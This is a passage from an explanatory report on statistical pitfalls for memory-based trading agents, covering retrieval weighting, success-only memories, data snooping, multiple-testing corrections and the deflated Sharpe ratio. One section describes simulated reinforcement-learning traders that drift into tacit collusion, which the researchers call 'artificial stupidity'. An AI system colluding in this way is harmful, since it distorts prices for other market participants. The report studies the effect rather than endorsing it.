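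The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of six settings, new rules drawn from records made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. But the agent may retrieve similar rules for hard tasks, in which case both the old and the new rule would be flagged even if neither caused failures. Discarding guidance also leaves part of the loop in place, because the agent keeps the record of actions the guidance shaped.

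Stored rules can help when they are correct. In a trial on 30 software tasks, Qwen succeeded on 40% with correct rules written in advance, 23% with no rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The difference between no rules and incorrect rules is one task. Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule on the shopping tasks, the success rate of an agent with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to the discarding agent lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

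### How far resemblance should move a decision

All of these experiments used tasks with far clearer feedback than markets give. A query to a hospital database either returns the right answer or doesn't, and an egg in a text game is either hot or cold. A trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether the decision behind it was good.

The difference matters because the right weight for a past case depends on how noisy its outcome was. Suppose each kind of situation has its own true average return, and that these averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Each single outcome adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. An agent retrieves $n$ past cases of exactly the same kind as the present one. The best estimate starts from the usual return across all situations and moves towards the average of the retrieved cases by the fraction

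$$w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If $\tau$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ and the agent retrieves four cases, as the hospital agent does, then

$$w=\frac{4\times 0.01}{4\times 0.01+1}\approx 0.04$$

So if four similar cases returned 1% more than usual, the agent should expect about 0.04% more than usual this time. It would need 100 such cases to justify a weight of one half. An agent that copies the retrieved result expects the 1% to recur, which amounts to a weight near 1. Its average squared error in estimating the true return is $\sigma^2/4$, which is 25 times the $\sigma^2/100$ of an agent that ignores the cases. With four cases, even the ideal weight gives an error only 4% lower than ignoring them.

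These assumptions overstate the weight that retrieved cases deserve. For a forecaster who is right 52% of the time, the average gain per bet is only 0.04 of its standard deviation. If average gains differ between situations by that much, the weight for four cases falls below 0.01. Retrieved cases are also never exactly the same kind as the present one. If their true average gain has a correlation of 0.5 with that of the present case, the weight halves.

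When a task gives clear feedback, the same formula favors copying past cases. If the differences between situations are three times as large as the noise, a single past case deserves a weight of $9/(9+1)$, or 0.9. Experience-following is therefore sensible for an agent that writes database queries, but it is a fault when an agent of the same design works in a market.

The weight a trading agent gives to past cases affects whether a trade is worth its cost, even if the usual return is zero and weights of 0.04 and 1 therefore favour the same direction. Suppose the noise is 1% per trade, the true averages vary by 0.1%, both follow a bell curve, and trading costs 0.05%. An agent that uses the correct weight, 0.04, expects to cover the cost only when its four past cases average more than 1.3% in one direction, which happens about 1% of the time. An agent that takes the average at face value trades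 whenever it exceeds 0.05% in either direction, which happens 92% of the time. It earns about 0.017% per trade before costs and loses about 0.033% after them.

### Why keeping only successes barely helps

The best policy in Xiong and colleagues' table was to store only work that matched the known answer. The obvious equivalent for a trading agent is to store only profitable trades, but a profit says very little about the rule behind it. Suppose half of an agent's rules are right 52% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. After one success, the probability that the rule is one of the skilled ones is

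$$\frac{0.5\times 0.52}{0.5\times 0.52+0.5\times 0.50}=\frac{0.52}{1.02}\approx 0.51$$

The filter has raised the probability that a rule is skilled from 50% to 51%. Ten successes in a row would raise it to 60%. A typical skilled rule needs about 3,700 recorded outcomes, including failures, before the probability reaches 95%. If skilled rules were right 95% of the time and bad ones 5%, a single success would raise the probability to 95%.

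The filter also does harm by hiding failures. An agent that retrieves four cases from a memory of successes always sees four profitable trades, whether the rule behind them is right 52% of the time or 50%. The model can't work out the success rate from the prompt because the harness has removed the losing trades.

Deleting rules that have done badly has the same problem. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had been used at least five times with poor average results. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. Profit is also a noisy measure of whether a rule works. If a trading agent deletes every rule that is wrong in at least three of its first five trades, it deletes 50% of the rules with no skill and 46% of the skilled ones.

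Markets add a further difficulty because most shares rise and fall together. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) notes that noisy returns can hide which decision caused a gain or loss. In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) argue that when an agent credits a memory with the outcome of the decision that used it, the credit mostly reflects the market's move that day. If the market rises 2%, almost any memory that led to a purchase looks useful. They report that agents that learn this way often do worse than a portfolio split equally across all the available assets.

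Wu and colleagues' own agent writes eight drafts of each decision, each with a different subset of the retrieved memories. It estimates a memory's contribution as the average difference between the drafts that used it and those that didn't. All the drafts face the same market, so the comparison cancels out the market movement they share. Across five benchmark settings, the agent's average utility score was 21.2% higher than that of the best rival that learns from experience. Wu and colleagues caution that the estimates remain noisy and may not hold on new dates. If one draft buys a share and another doesn't, the difference between them still includes random movement in that share's price.

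### Good actions abandoned after bad luck

Noise can also make an agent drop something that works. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, showed this with simulated traders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. These traders aren't language models. Each keeps a table with an estimated value $Q$ for every action $x$ in every state of the market $s$, and updates one entry after each trade:

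$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,x)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,x)+\alpha\big[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $s'$ the next state and $\rho$ a discount on future profits. The forgetting rate $\alpha$, which was 0.01 in the main experiments, sets how much the latest result counts. The trader usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random action instead, but less often as the simulation goes on.

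In the simulation, two such traders know what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. If the random orders go in the same direction as a trader's own, they move the price against the trader, who can lose money on a good decision. If they go the other way, the trader makes an unusually large profit. Bigger orders make both effects bigger.

Bad luck distorts learning for longer than good luck does. For example, a trader might choose between a large order worth 2 on average and a small one worth 1. If lucky trades push its estimate for the large order up to 4, it keeps choosing that order, and further results bring the estimate back towards 2. If unlucky trades push the estimate down to 0.5, the trader switches to the small order and collects almost no new results for the large one, so the estimate stays too low.

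Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, continuing each one until the traders' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods. When random orders were large, nearly all the simulations ended with traders that had wrongly given up on large orders. To check this, the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order for a single period. That trader earned more but went back to the smaller order in the next period.

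More data didn't solve the problem. Each trader had tried each action more than a million times on average before random exploration ended. But with a constant forgetting rate of 0.01, old results count for less over time, so the estimate is only about as precise as a plain average of the last 200 outcomes. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues found that faster forgetting made the bias worse.

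The two traders jointly benefited from the mistake. Their smaller orders moved the price less, so both earned more than they would have under full competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When random orders were small, the traders also earned more than under competition, but this was because each responded to signs of aggressive trading by trading aggressively itself.

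A language-model agent with a memory can keep a false warning because it stops testing it. If the agent loses money on one purchase after a two-day price fall and stores the warning "don't buy after falls", it makes no more such purchases and never collects evidence against the warning. A rule based on a lucky gain stays in use, so later losses can show that it is wrong, unless the agent stores only its successes.

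## How choosing the best of many trials inflates results

An agent that has found a pattern often backtests several versions of it and keeps the one with the best result. A measured Sharpe ratio reflects both skill and luck, and the best of many versions has usually had more luck than the others. Its result therefore overstates what it will earn, even if the agent ran every backtest correctly. The size of this bias depends mainly on how many versions the agent tried and how much data it had.

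### Data snooping

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) defines data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw a conclusion. Usually, this means choosing a hypothesis because it fits the data and then testing it on the same data.

White compares this to a newsletter scam. Suppose a swindler writes to 10,240 investors, telling half that the market will rise next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the swindler does the same with only the investors whose last forecast was correct. After ten weeks, ten investors have received ten correct forecasts in a row. They may work out that a guesser would manage this only once in 1,024 attempts, but they don't know about the other 10,230 investors.

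Lo (1994), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Financial Analysis*, explains that finance is especially prone to the problem because so many people study the same datasets. A physicist can repeat an experiment to get new data, but there is only one history of US share prices. Lo and MacKinlay warned in 1990 that the bias in a field grows with the number of studies on it. A researcher who runs a single test may still be part of a large search if the idea for the test came from earlier work on the same prices.

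### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose an agent backtests $N$ strategies that have no skill and whose results are independent. With $y$ years of data, each measured annual Sharpe ratio roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{y}$. Multiplying each ratio by $\sqrt{y}$ gives a score with a standard deviation of 1. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) derives how high the best of these scores should be.

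Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one score is below $x$. The best score is below $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, so for large $N$ and high $x$

$$P(\text{best}\le x)=\Phi(x)^N\approx e^{-N[1-\Phi(x)]}$$

The quantity $N[1-\Phi(x)]$ is the average number of strategies that score above $x$. Let $a$ be the score at which this number is 1, and $a+b$ the score at which it has fallen to $1/e$, or about 0.37:

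$$a=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),\qquad a+b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

In this range the number falls roughly exponentially, so it is close to $e^{-(x-a)/b}$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$P(\text{best}\le x)\approx \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-a)/b}\right)$$

This is a Gumbel distribution, which has a mean of $a+\gamma b$, where $\gamma\approx 0.5772$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{y}$ turns the score back into an annual Sharpe ratio:

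$$E[\text{best } SR]\approx\frac{a+\gamma b}{\sqrt{y}}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,a+\gamma\,(a+b)}{\sqrt{y}}$$

For 100 strategies, $a$ is 2.326 and $a+b$ is 2.680, so with five years of data the expected best ratio is

$$\frac{0.423\times 2.326+0.577\times 2.680}{\sqrt{5}}=\frac{2.53}{2.236}\approx 1.13$$

The best of 100 worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.13. The approximation is good, since the exact numerator is 2.51. The best strategy's t-statistic is about 2.5, which someone who doesn't know about the other 99 trials would read as a p-value of about 1%. The best Sharpe ratio is above 1.47 one time in twenty.

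The same bias affects strategies with some skill. If all 100 strategies had a true ratio of 0.3, the best would show about 1.43 in the backtest and then average 0.3 afterward.

### How much history a search uses up

Bailey and colleagues also turn the formula round to find the minimum backtest length. This is the number of years at which the expected best ratio among $N$ worthless strategies falls to a chosen target:

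$$y_{\min}\approx\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-1/(Ne))}{SR_{\text{target}}}\right)^2$$

| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio over five years | Minimum backtest length for a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 years |

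With five years of data, the best of 45 independent trials can be expected to reach a ratio of 1 by luck alone. With two years, about seven trials are enough. The first few trials cause most of the inflation, because the expected best ratio grows more slowly with each added trial.

A backtest that only meets the minimum length is still weak evidence. The best of 45 worthless strategies over five years has an annualized Sharpe ratio above 1 about 44% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 9.3 years of data. Bailey and colleagues therefore describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

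Even a simple rule can produce a large search. Seven settings with two options each give 128 versions, and if these behave like independent trials, the best has an expected ratio of about 2.6 on one year of data.

In a simulation, Bailey and colleagues generated random series with no trend, split each one in half and selected the series with the best first half. The selected series had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in the first half and about zero in the second. Such a strategy would lose money after trading costs.

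The result can be worse than zero if a strategy's cumulative profit tends to return to a long-run level, because losses are then likely to follow a lucky run. Bailey and colleagues argue that this often happens in finance, for example when too many investors crowd into the same trade. But this tendency is an additional assumption, and it doesn't hold when returns are independent over time.

### Why overlapping trials count for less

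Real trials are rarely independent. A rule based on a 17-day average price makes almost the same trades as one based on an 18-day average, so testing both gives luck little more chance than testing one. If every pair of trials has the same correlation $\rho$, each score consists of a part that all trials share and a part of its own. Choosing the best trial can exploit only the second part, so

$$E[\text{best } SR]_{\text{correlated}}=\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\times\;E[\text{best } SR]_{\text{independent}}$$

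If 100 worthless strategies have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the best of them has an expected ratio of 0.80 over five years, the same as the best of about 16 independent strategies. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected ratio is 0.36, the same as the best of about three independent strategies.

White's study of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, shows how much choosing the best of many trials can matter. White took 29 indicators that traders calculate from past prices, such as momentum and differences between moving averages, and built a forecasting model from each of the 3,654 possible combinations of three. Over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best model correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall on 54.7% of days. A benchmark that used only the average past return was right on 50.8%.

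Taken alone, the best model had a p-value of 0.0036. When White accounted for the whole search, the p-value rose to 0.204, so luck could plausibly explain the result. But if the 3,654 models had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have had a p-value as low as 0.0036 by luck. About 63 independent trials would be enough to give a 20% chance of a p-value that low.

Bailey and colleagues give a similar example with a random series of 1,000 daily prices, or about four years. They searched 8,800 trading rules that differed in the day of the month to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule, which entered on the eleventh business day of each month and held for four days, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By a standard test, the probability that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1%. The formula gives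 an expected best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules and about 1.27 for 100. This suggests that the rules overlapped heavily, though a single simulation can't show precisely how many were effectively independent.

Overlap between rules therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Analysts will reject too many good strategies if they treat thousands of similar rules as independent, and accept too many bad ones if they ignore how many rules they tried.

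### Trials that nobody counts

The number of tests a researcher reports is usually lower than the number of trials. Suppose an analyst plots the average return for each weekday, notices that Mondays look bad and tests only Mondays. That one test counts as five trials, because with slightly different data the analyst would have tested a different day. If all five true averages are zero and the results are independent, the most extreme weekday has a p-value below 5% about 23% of the time, since $1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$.

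Choices based on other people's results have the same effect. Lo and MacKinlay studied the common practice of grouping shares by a characteristic, such as company size, because earlier work had linked it to returns. Testing a theory on those groups can give misleading results if the test uses the same data as the earlier work. Famous trading rules have the same problem, because people remember the ones that worked. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White therefore took the 26 rules from an earlier study, added many others that traders might have tried, and judged the rules against this larger set on 100 years of Dow Jones data.

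Held-out data don't prevent this inflation if the developer also uses them to choose a strategy. Suppose a developer tests ten worthless versions of a strategy on a year of held-out data and deploys the one that does best. The winner's expected Sharpe ratio on those data is about 1.57. To avoid this problem, the investment researchers Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would report its results on new data six months later. Bailey and colleagues call this a rare good example.

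Research on trading agents has the same weakness. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. The developers of FinMem, the trading agent with a layered memory, chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test period. They also repeated their experiment five times and ran a significance test, but Xu and colleagues point out that neither step corrects for the choice of setting. Repeating a run shows how much the model's randomness changes the result, but every repetition uses the same market history, which may have favoured that setting by chance.

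An agent can also make many of these choices without anyone seeing them. Gencay (2026) notes in *What survives honest evaluation?* that an agent may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

### The dispute over published predictors

For decades, academic finance researchers have collectively run a large search for characteristics of companies, such as size or recent returns, that predict which shares will do better. To test a characteristic, they typically sort shares by it, then calculate the t-statistic of the average return from buying the 10% that should do best and selling short the 10% that should do worst (a bet that their prices will fall). Researchers disagree about how many of the published predictors are real.

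In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) collected 316 predictors from 313 papers. Researchers published about one new predictor a year in the 1980s and about 18 a year by the end of the period studied. Harvey and colleagues applied several corrections for multiple testing to the 296 predictors with significant results. Between 80 and 158 of them (27% to 53%) were no longer significant, depending on the correction.

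Harvey and colleagues conclude that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, although only the strictest correction rejected more than half of the predictors. They recommend requiring a t-statistic above 3 for a new predictor, instead of the usual 2. The threshold could be somewhat lower for a predictor derived from economic theory, because theory limits how many candidates researchers can try.

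These figures depend on how many failed trials went unpublished, which nobody can observe. Harvey and colleagues estimate that 71% of the predictors researchers tried are missing from their collection. In a second model, they assume a correlation of 0.2 between the returns of different predictors, which they consider realistic. Whether most of the predictors tried were worthless then depends on the share of barely significant results that went unpublished. If half did, the model implies that researchers tried about 1,400 predictors, of which 44% were worthless. If two thirds did, it implies that they tried about 2,700, of which 72% were worthless.

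In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 predictors. Of these, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% failed to reach 2.78, a threshold that allows for multiple testing. Their method gives little weight to microcaps, the smallest listed companies, which make up about 60% of US listed companies but only about 3% of the market's value. Over the time periods of the original studies, the failure rate at the 1.96 threshold was still 65%, but it fell to 43% when they gave microcaps more weight.

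Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, reached nearly the opposite result by staying close to the original methods and checking what each paper had reported. Of 161 predictors with clear evidence in the original papers, 158 again had a t-statistic above 1.96. They explain that the 452 predictors of Hou and colleagues come from only 240 characteristics, because many differ only in how often the investor updates the portfolio. Only 118 of the 240 had clear evidence in the original papers. In Chen and Zimmermann's tests, 117 of those had a t-statistic above 1.96, and the other had one of 1.93.

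This is good evidence that the original researchers did their calculations correctly, but it does little to rule out data snooping, because a lucky pattern will appear again whenever someone analyses the same data in the same way.

McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 predictors of stock returns on data from after the periods in which researchers had found them. Compared with the original periods, average returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Data snooping can explain the first drop, which would have been about 100% if all the predictors had been worthless. The further drop probably reflects investors trading on the published results.

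Harvey and colleagues object that McLean and Pontiff left out 12 of the 97 predictors because they couldn't reproduce the original results. Counting the returns on those 12 as entirely lost would raise the first figure from 26% to roughly 35%, so most of the average return would still remain.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) are also optimistic in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reporting a replication rate of 82%. They group the predictors into 13 themes and use a Bayesian model, which combines the evidence for each predictor with the evidence for the others. Harvey and colleagues' corrections start by assuming that a predictor has no true return, so they generally require stronger evidence when more predictors have been tried. The Bayesian model instead estimates how much true returns vary across all the predictors. If many predictors do well, the case for similar ones is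 stronger.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018) use the same kind of reasoning in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They estimate that correcting for selective publication lowers the returns of 156 portfolios by only 12%, because returns differed more from one predictor to another than luck alone could explain. In a simplified version of the argument, the t-statistics of worthless predictors would have a standard deviation of 1. If the observed standard deviation is $s$ and the true average is zero, luck accounts for a share $1/s^2$ of the variance, and the best estimate of each return is the measured return reduced by that share. A 12% reduction corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9.

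Much of the dispute arises because the researchers ask different questions. Hou and colleagues measure whether a characteristic predicts returns among companies large enough to matter to most investors, while Chen and Zimmermann measure whether a published result can be reproduced. The deeper disagreement is over how many failures went unpublished and whether the success of other predictors should count as evidence. The results on new data suggest that many predictors were real, but they don't show that investors can still profit from them. Chen and Zimmermann cite work showing that trading costs wipe out most of the returns that remain after publication.

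The optimistic view doesn't justify trusting an agent's backtests either. Chen and Zimmermann find that a t-statistic of 1.8 is a high enough threshold for predictors that can pass journal review. A rule that an agent picks from thousands of automatically generated candidates hasn't been through that review, and the share of real patterns may be much smaller among those candidates than among predictors that can pass it.

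## Corrections for multiple testing and backtest overfitting

Statisticians have several ways to correct a result for the search that produced it. The simplest need only a list of p-values. Others need the full return history of every strategy tried, so they can account for how much the strategies overlap. All of these corrections raise the standard a result has to meet without adding evidence, so they also reject more strategies that really work.

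### Limiting the chance of any false discovery

Harvey and Liu give an example of six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. An analyst who judged each strategy alone at the 5% level would accept five of them.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests $M$, up to a maximum of 1. The smallest p-value becomes 0.03 and the next 0.054, so only one strategy passes. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of accepting even one worthless strategy, at or below 5%. Each worthless strategy passes with probability at most $0.05/M$, and the probability that at least one passes can't exceed the sum of those probabilities. This holds however the strategies are correlated.

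Holm's method gives the same guarantee but accepts more strategies. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by $M$, the next by $M-1$ and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it:

$$p^{\text{Holm}}_{(i)}=\min\Big\{\max_{j\le i}\big[(M-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\big],\,1\Big\}$$

The second strategy now passes, because $5\times 0.009=0.045$. The third fails, because $4\times 0.0128=0.0512$, and so do the rest. To see why the guarantee still holds, suppose $m$ of the $M$ strategies are worthless. At most $M-m$ real ones can come before the first worthless one, so the method multiplies that strategy's p-value by at least $m$. This is at least as strict as a Bonferroni correction for $m$ worthless strategies, which is all the guarantee requires. Holm's method doesn't help someone who cares only about the single best strategy, because it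 multiplies the smallest p-value by $M$, as Bonferroni does.

If the tests are independent, the corrected p-value for the best of $N$ strategies is exactly $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is its p-value in a single test. Harvey and Liu convert the corrected p-value back into the Sharpe ratio that would give the same p-value in a single test. For example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a single-test p-value of 0.0008. Correcting for 200 trials raises the p-value to 0.15, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32.

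Harvey and Liu consider it a serious mistake to halve the Sharpe ratio of every backtest, as investors often do, because the right reduction depends on how high the ratio is. In their calculations, the reduction is almost always more than half for annual ratios below 0.4 and at most a quarter for ratios above 1.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

An investor who holds many strategies may tolerate a few worthless ones if most of the others work. Such an investor can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless strategies among those accepted.

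Suppose the analyst accepts every strategy with a p-value up to $t$, and this accepts $R$ strategies. At most about $Mt$ worthless ones should get through, so their share is at most about $Mt/R$. The method uses the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 5%. In terms of adjusted p-values,

$$p^{\text{BH}}_{(i)}=\min_{j\ge i}\frac{M\,p_{(j)}}{j}$$

For the fourth strategy this gives $6\times 0.0135/4=0.0203$. The first three get the same value, because a strategy can't have a higher adjusted p-value than a weaker one. The fifth gets 0.054 and fails.

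This guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Harvey and Liu use Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version, which holds under any dependence. It multiplies the values by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M$, which is 2.45 for six tests.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0203 | 0.0496 |
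| 0.0090 | 0.0540 | 0.0450 | 0.0203 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0768 | 0.0512 | 0.0203 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.0810 | 0.0512 | 0.0203 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0450 | 0.2700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.1323 |
| 0.0600 | 0.3600 | 0.0900 | 0.0600 | 0.1470 |
| Accepted at 5% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

(Harvey and Liu print 0.06 for the last two Benjamini–Yekutieli values because they leave out the constant there. This doesn't change which strategies pass.)

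A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many searches, so an individual accepted strategy can have less than a 95% chance of being real. The weakest strategies on the list are the most doubtful. A researcher can also weaken the test by adding effects already known to be real. Adding six such effects with tiny p-values lowers the fifth strategy's adjusted p-value from 0.054 to $12\times 0.045/11=0.049$, so the strategy passes without any new evidence for it.

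Harvey and Liu recommend the false discovery rate for finance and would reserve the family-wise error rate for cases where a single mistake is disastrous, such as a faulty part on a space mission. An agent about to put all its money into one strategy is arguably closer to the second kind of case.

### Tests that use every strategy's returns

Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst kind of dependence between strategies, because a list of p-values contains no information about it. White's Reality Check estimates the dependence from the data. It needs the returns of every strategy on the same dates, together with those of a benchmark such as cash or the index. Let $d_{k,t}$ be strategy $k$'s return on day $t$ minus the benchmark's, and $\bar d_k$ its average over $n$ days. The test measures the best strategy's lead over the benchmark:

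$$V=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$$

The analyst then finds out how large $V$ could be through luck by building artificial histories from the real one, a technique called the bootstrap:

1. Pick a random day and copy the results of all the strategies on that day.
2. With a probability of, say, 90%, copy the following day next. Otherwise, jump to a new random day. Continue until the artificial history has $n$ days.
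3. Calculate each strategy's average in the artificial history, subtract its average in the real one, and multiply by $\sqrt n$. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat all this 1,000 times or more. The p-value is the share of recorded results that are at least as large as $V$.

Copying runs of days, here averaging ten days, preserves patterns such as volatile weeks. Copying all the strategies together preserves their correlations, so near-duplicates hardly raise the maximum. Subtracting the real averages simulates the case where no strategy beats the benchmark. This procedure produced the corrected p-value of 0.204 in White's study of the S&P 500.

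If no strategy beats the benchmark and the history is long enough, the Reality Check wrongly accepts the best one at most about 5% of the time. But it treats even a terrible strategy as equal to the benchmark, so adding bad strategies to the list can hide a good one. It also compares raw averages, which lets the most volatile strategies dominate the maximum.

Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability changes two steps. It divides each average by its standard error, which puts calm and volatile strategies on the same scale. It also stops treating very poor strategies as equal to the benchmark. If a strategy's t-statistic is below $-\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, or about −1.98 for 1,260 days, the analyst leaves its average in place in step 3, so that strategy rarely produces the maximum.

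*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes Hansen's test as a less conservative extension of White's Reality Check. If an agent tests 100 independent, equally volatile strategies, 90 of which clearly lose money, the best one needs a t-statistic of about 3.28 to pass the Reality Check at the 5% level, but only about 2.57 to pass Hansen's test.

Both tests can show that the best strategy beats the benchmark, but they don't identify which others do. Romano–Wolf stepwise testing, also from 2005, repeats the bootstrap to find them. The six p-values above correspond to t-statistics of 2.81, 2.61, 2.49, 2.47, 2.00 and 1.88. If each pair of strategies has a correlation of 0.5, the largest of six t-statistics exceeds 2.57 in absolute value by chance 5% of the time. Two strategies exceed that value, so the analyst accepts them and removes them from the list.

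For the four strategies that remain, the critical value falls to 2.44, and two more pass. For the last two, it falls to 2.21, and neither passes. Because the procedure uses the correlation between the strategies, it accepts four of them, whereas Holm's method accepted two with the same 5% limit on the chance of any false discovery.

All three bootstrap tests need the returns of every strategy tried, including the abandoned ones. Their artificial histories also can't include any kind of event, such as a market crash, that is missing from the real data.

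### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for the best strategy found in a search. The correction needs only summary figures. It compares the strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest ratio expected from luck alone, and allows for error in measuring the strategy's ratio.

That error comes from two sources, because the ratio $SR=\mu/\sigma$ depends on both the average return $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. Small errors in the average and the variance change the ratio by about

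$$\delta SR\approx\frac{\delta\mu}{\sigma}-\frac{SR}{2}\,\frac{\delta(\sigma^2)}{\sigma^2}$$

With $T$ independent returns, the error in the average has a variance of $\sigma^2/T$ and the error in the variance has one of $\sigma^4(\gamma_4-1)/T$. Their covariance is $\gamma_3\sigma^3/T$. Here $\gamma_3$ is the skewness, which is negative if extreme losses are more common than extreme gains, and $\gamma_4$ is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Combining these gives

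$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{SR})\approx\frac{1}{T}\left(1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,SR^2\right)$$

The square root of this variance, calculated from the measured ratio and with $T-1$ in place of $T$, is the standard error $s$. The deflated Sharpe ratio divides the strategy's lead over the luck threshold $SR_0$ by $s$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR_0}{s}\right)$$

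$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\,(a+\gamma b)$$

Here $a+\gamma b$ is the previous section's expected best score among $N$ worthless trials (2.53 for 100 trials), and $\sqrt V$ is the measured standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The formula uses per-period ratios, so an analyst with daily returns divides annual ratios by $\sqrt{252}$.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,260 days, or five years, and its returns follow a bell curve. The daily ratio is $1.5/15.87=0.0945$. If this was the only trial, the threshold is zero, and the score is

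$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.0945\times\sqrt{1259}}{\sqrt{1+0.0945^2/2}}\right)=\Phi(3.35)\approx 0.9996$$

Now suppose the strategy is the best of 100 whose annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45. The threshold is $0.45\times 2.53=1.14$ a year, or 0.0717 a day, and

$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(0.0945-0.0717)\times\sqrt{1259}}{\sqrt{1+0.0945^2/2}}\right)=\Phi(0.81)\approx 0.79$$

The strategy scores 0.79, below the usual requirement of 0.95. It would need an annual ratio of about 1.88 to pass. The number of trials affects the score far more here than the shape of the returns does. A skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, which would mean frequent large losses, would lower the score only to 0.78.

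A deflated ratio of 0.95 requires evidence that the true ratio is above 1.14, not merely above zero, so the score of 0.79 does not mean that the strategy has a 21% chance of being worthless. This standard is stricter than a one-sided Bonferroni test, which would narrowly accept the strategy because, if all 100 strategies were worthless and independent, the best would reach a ratio of 1.5 only about 4% of the time ($100\times 0.0004=0.04$). Under the same assumptions, the best strategy would have a deflated ratio above 0.95 in only about 0.15% of searches. A low score therefore means that the backtest is weak evidence of a very good strategy, and a strategy with a modest edge can easily get one.

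A short test can make the threshold too high for any realistic strategy to meet. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, applied the formula after 545 recorded trials with only 139 days of test data. The threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above that of any strategy in the study. Many of the trials had measured something other than a Sharpe ratio, so the study couldn't calculate the variance between trials and used the theoretical variance of a single estimate instead.

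The standard error formula also assumes that returns are independent over time, but in real markets volatile days tend to follow volatile days. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a replacement formula that accounts for this.

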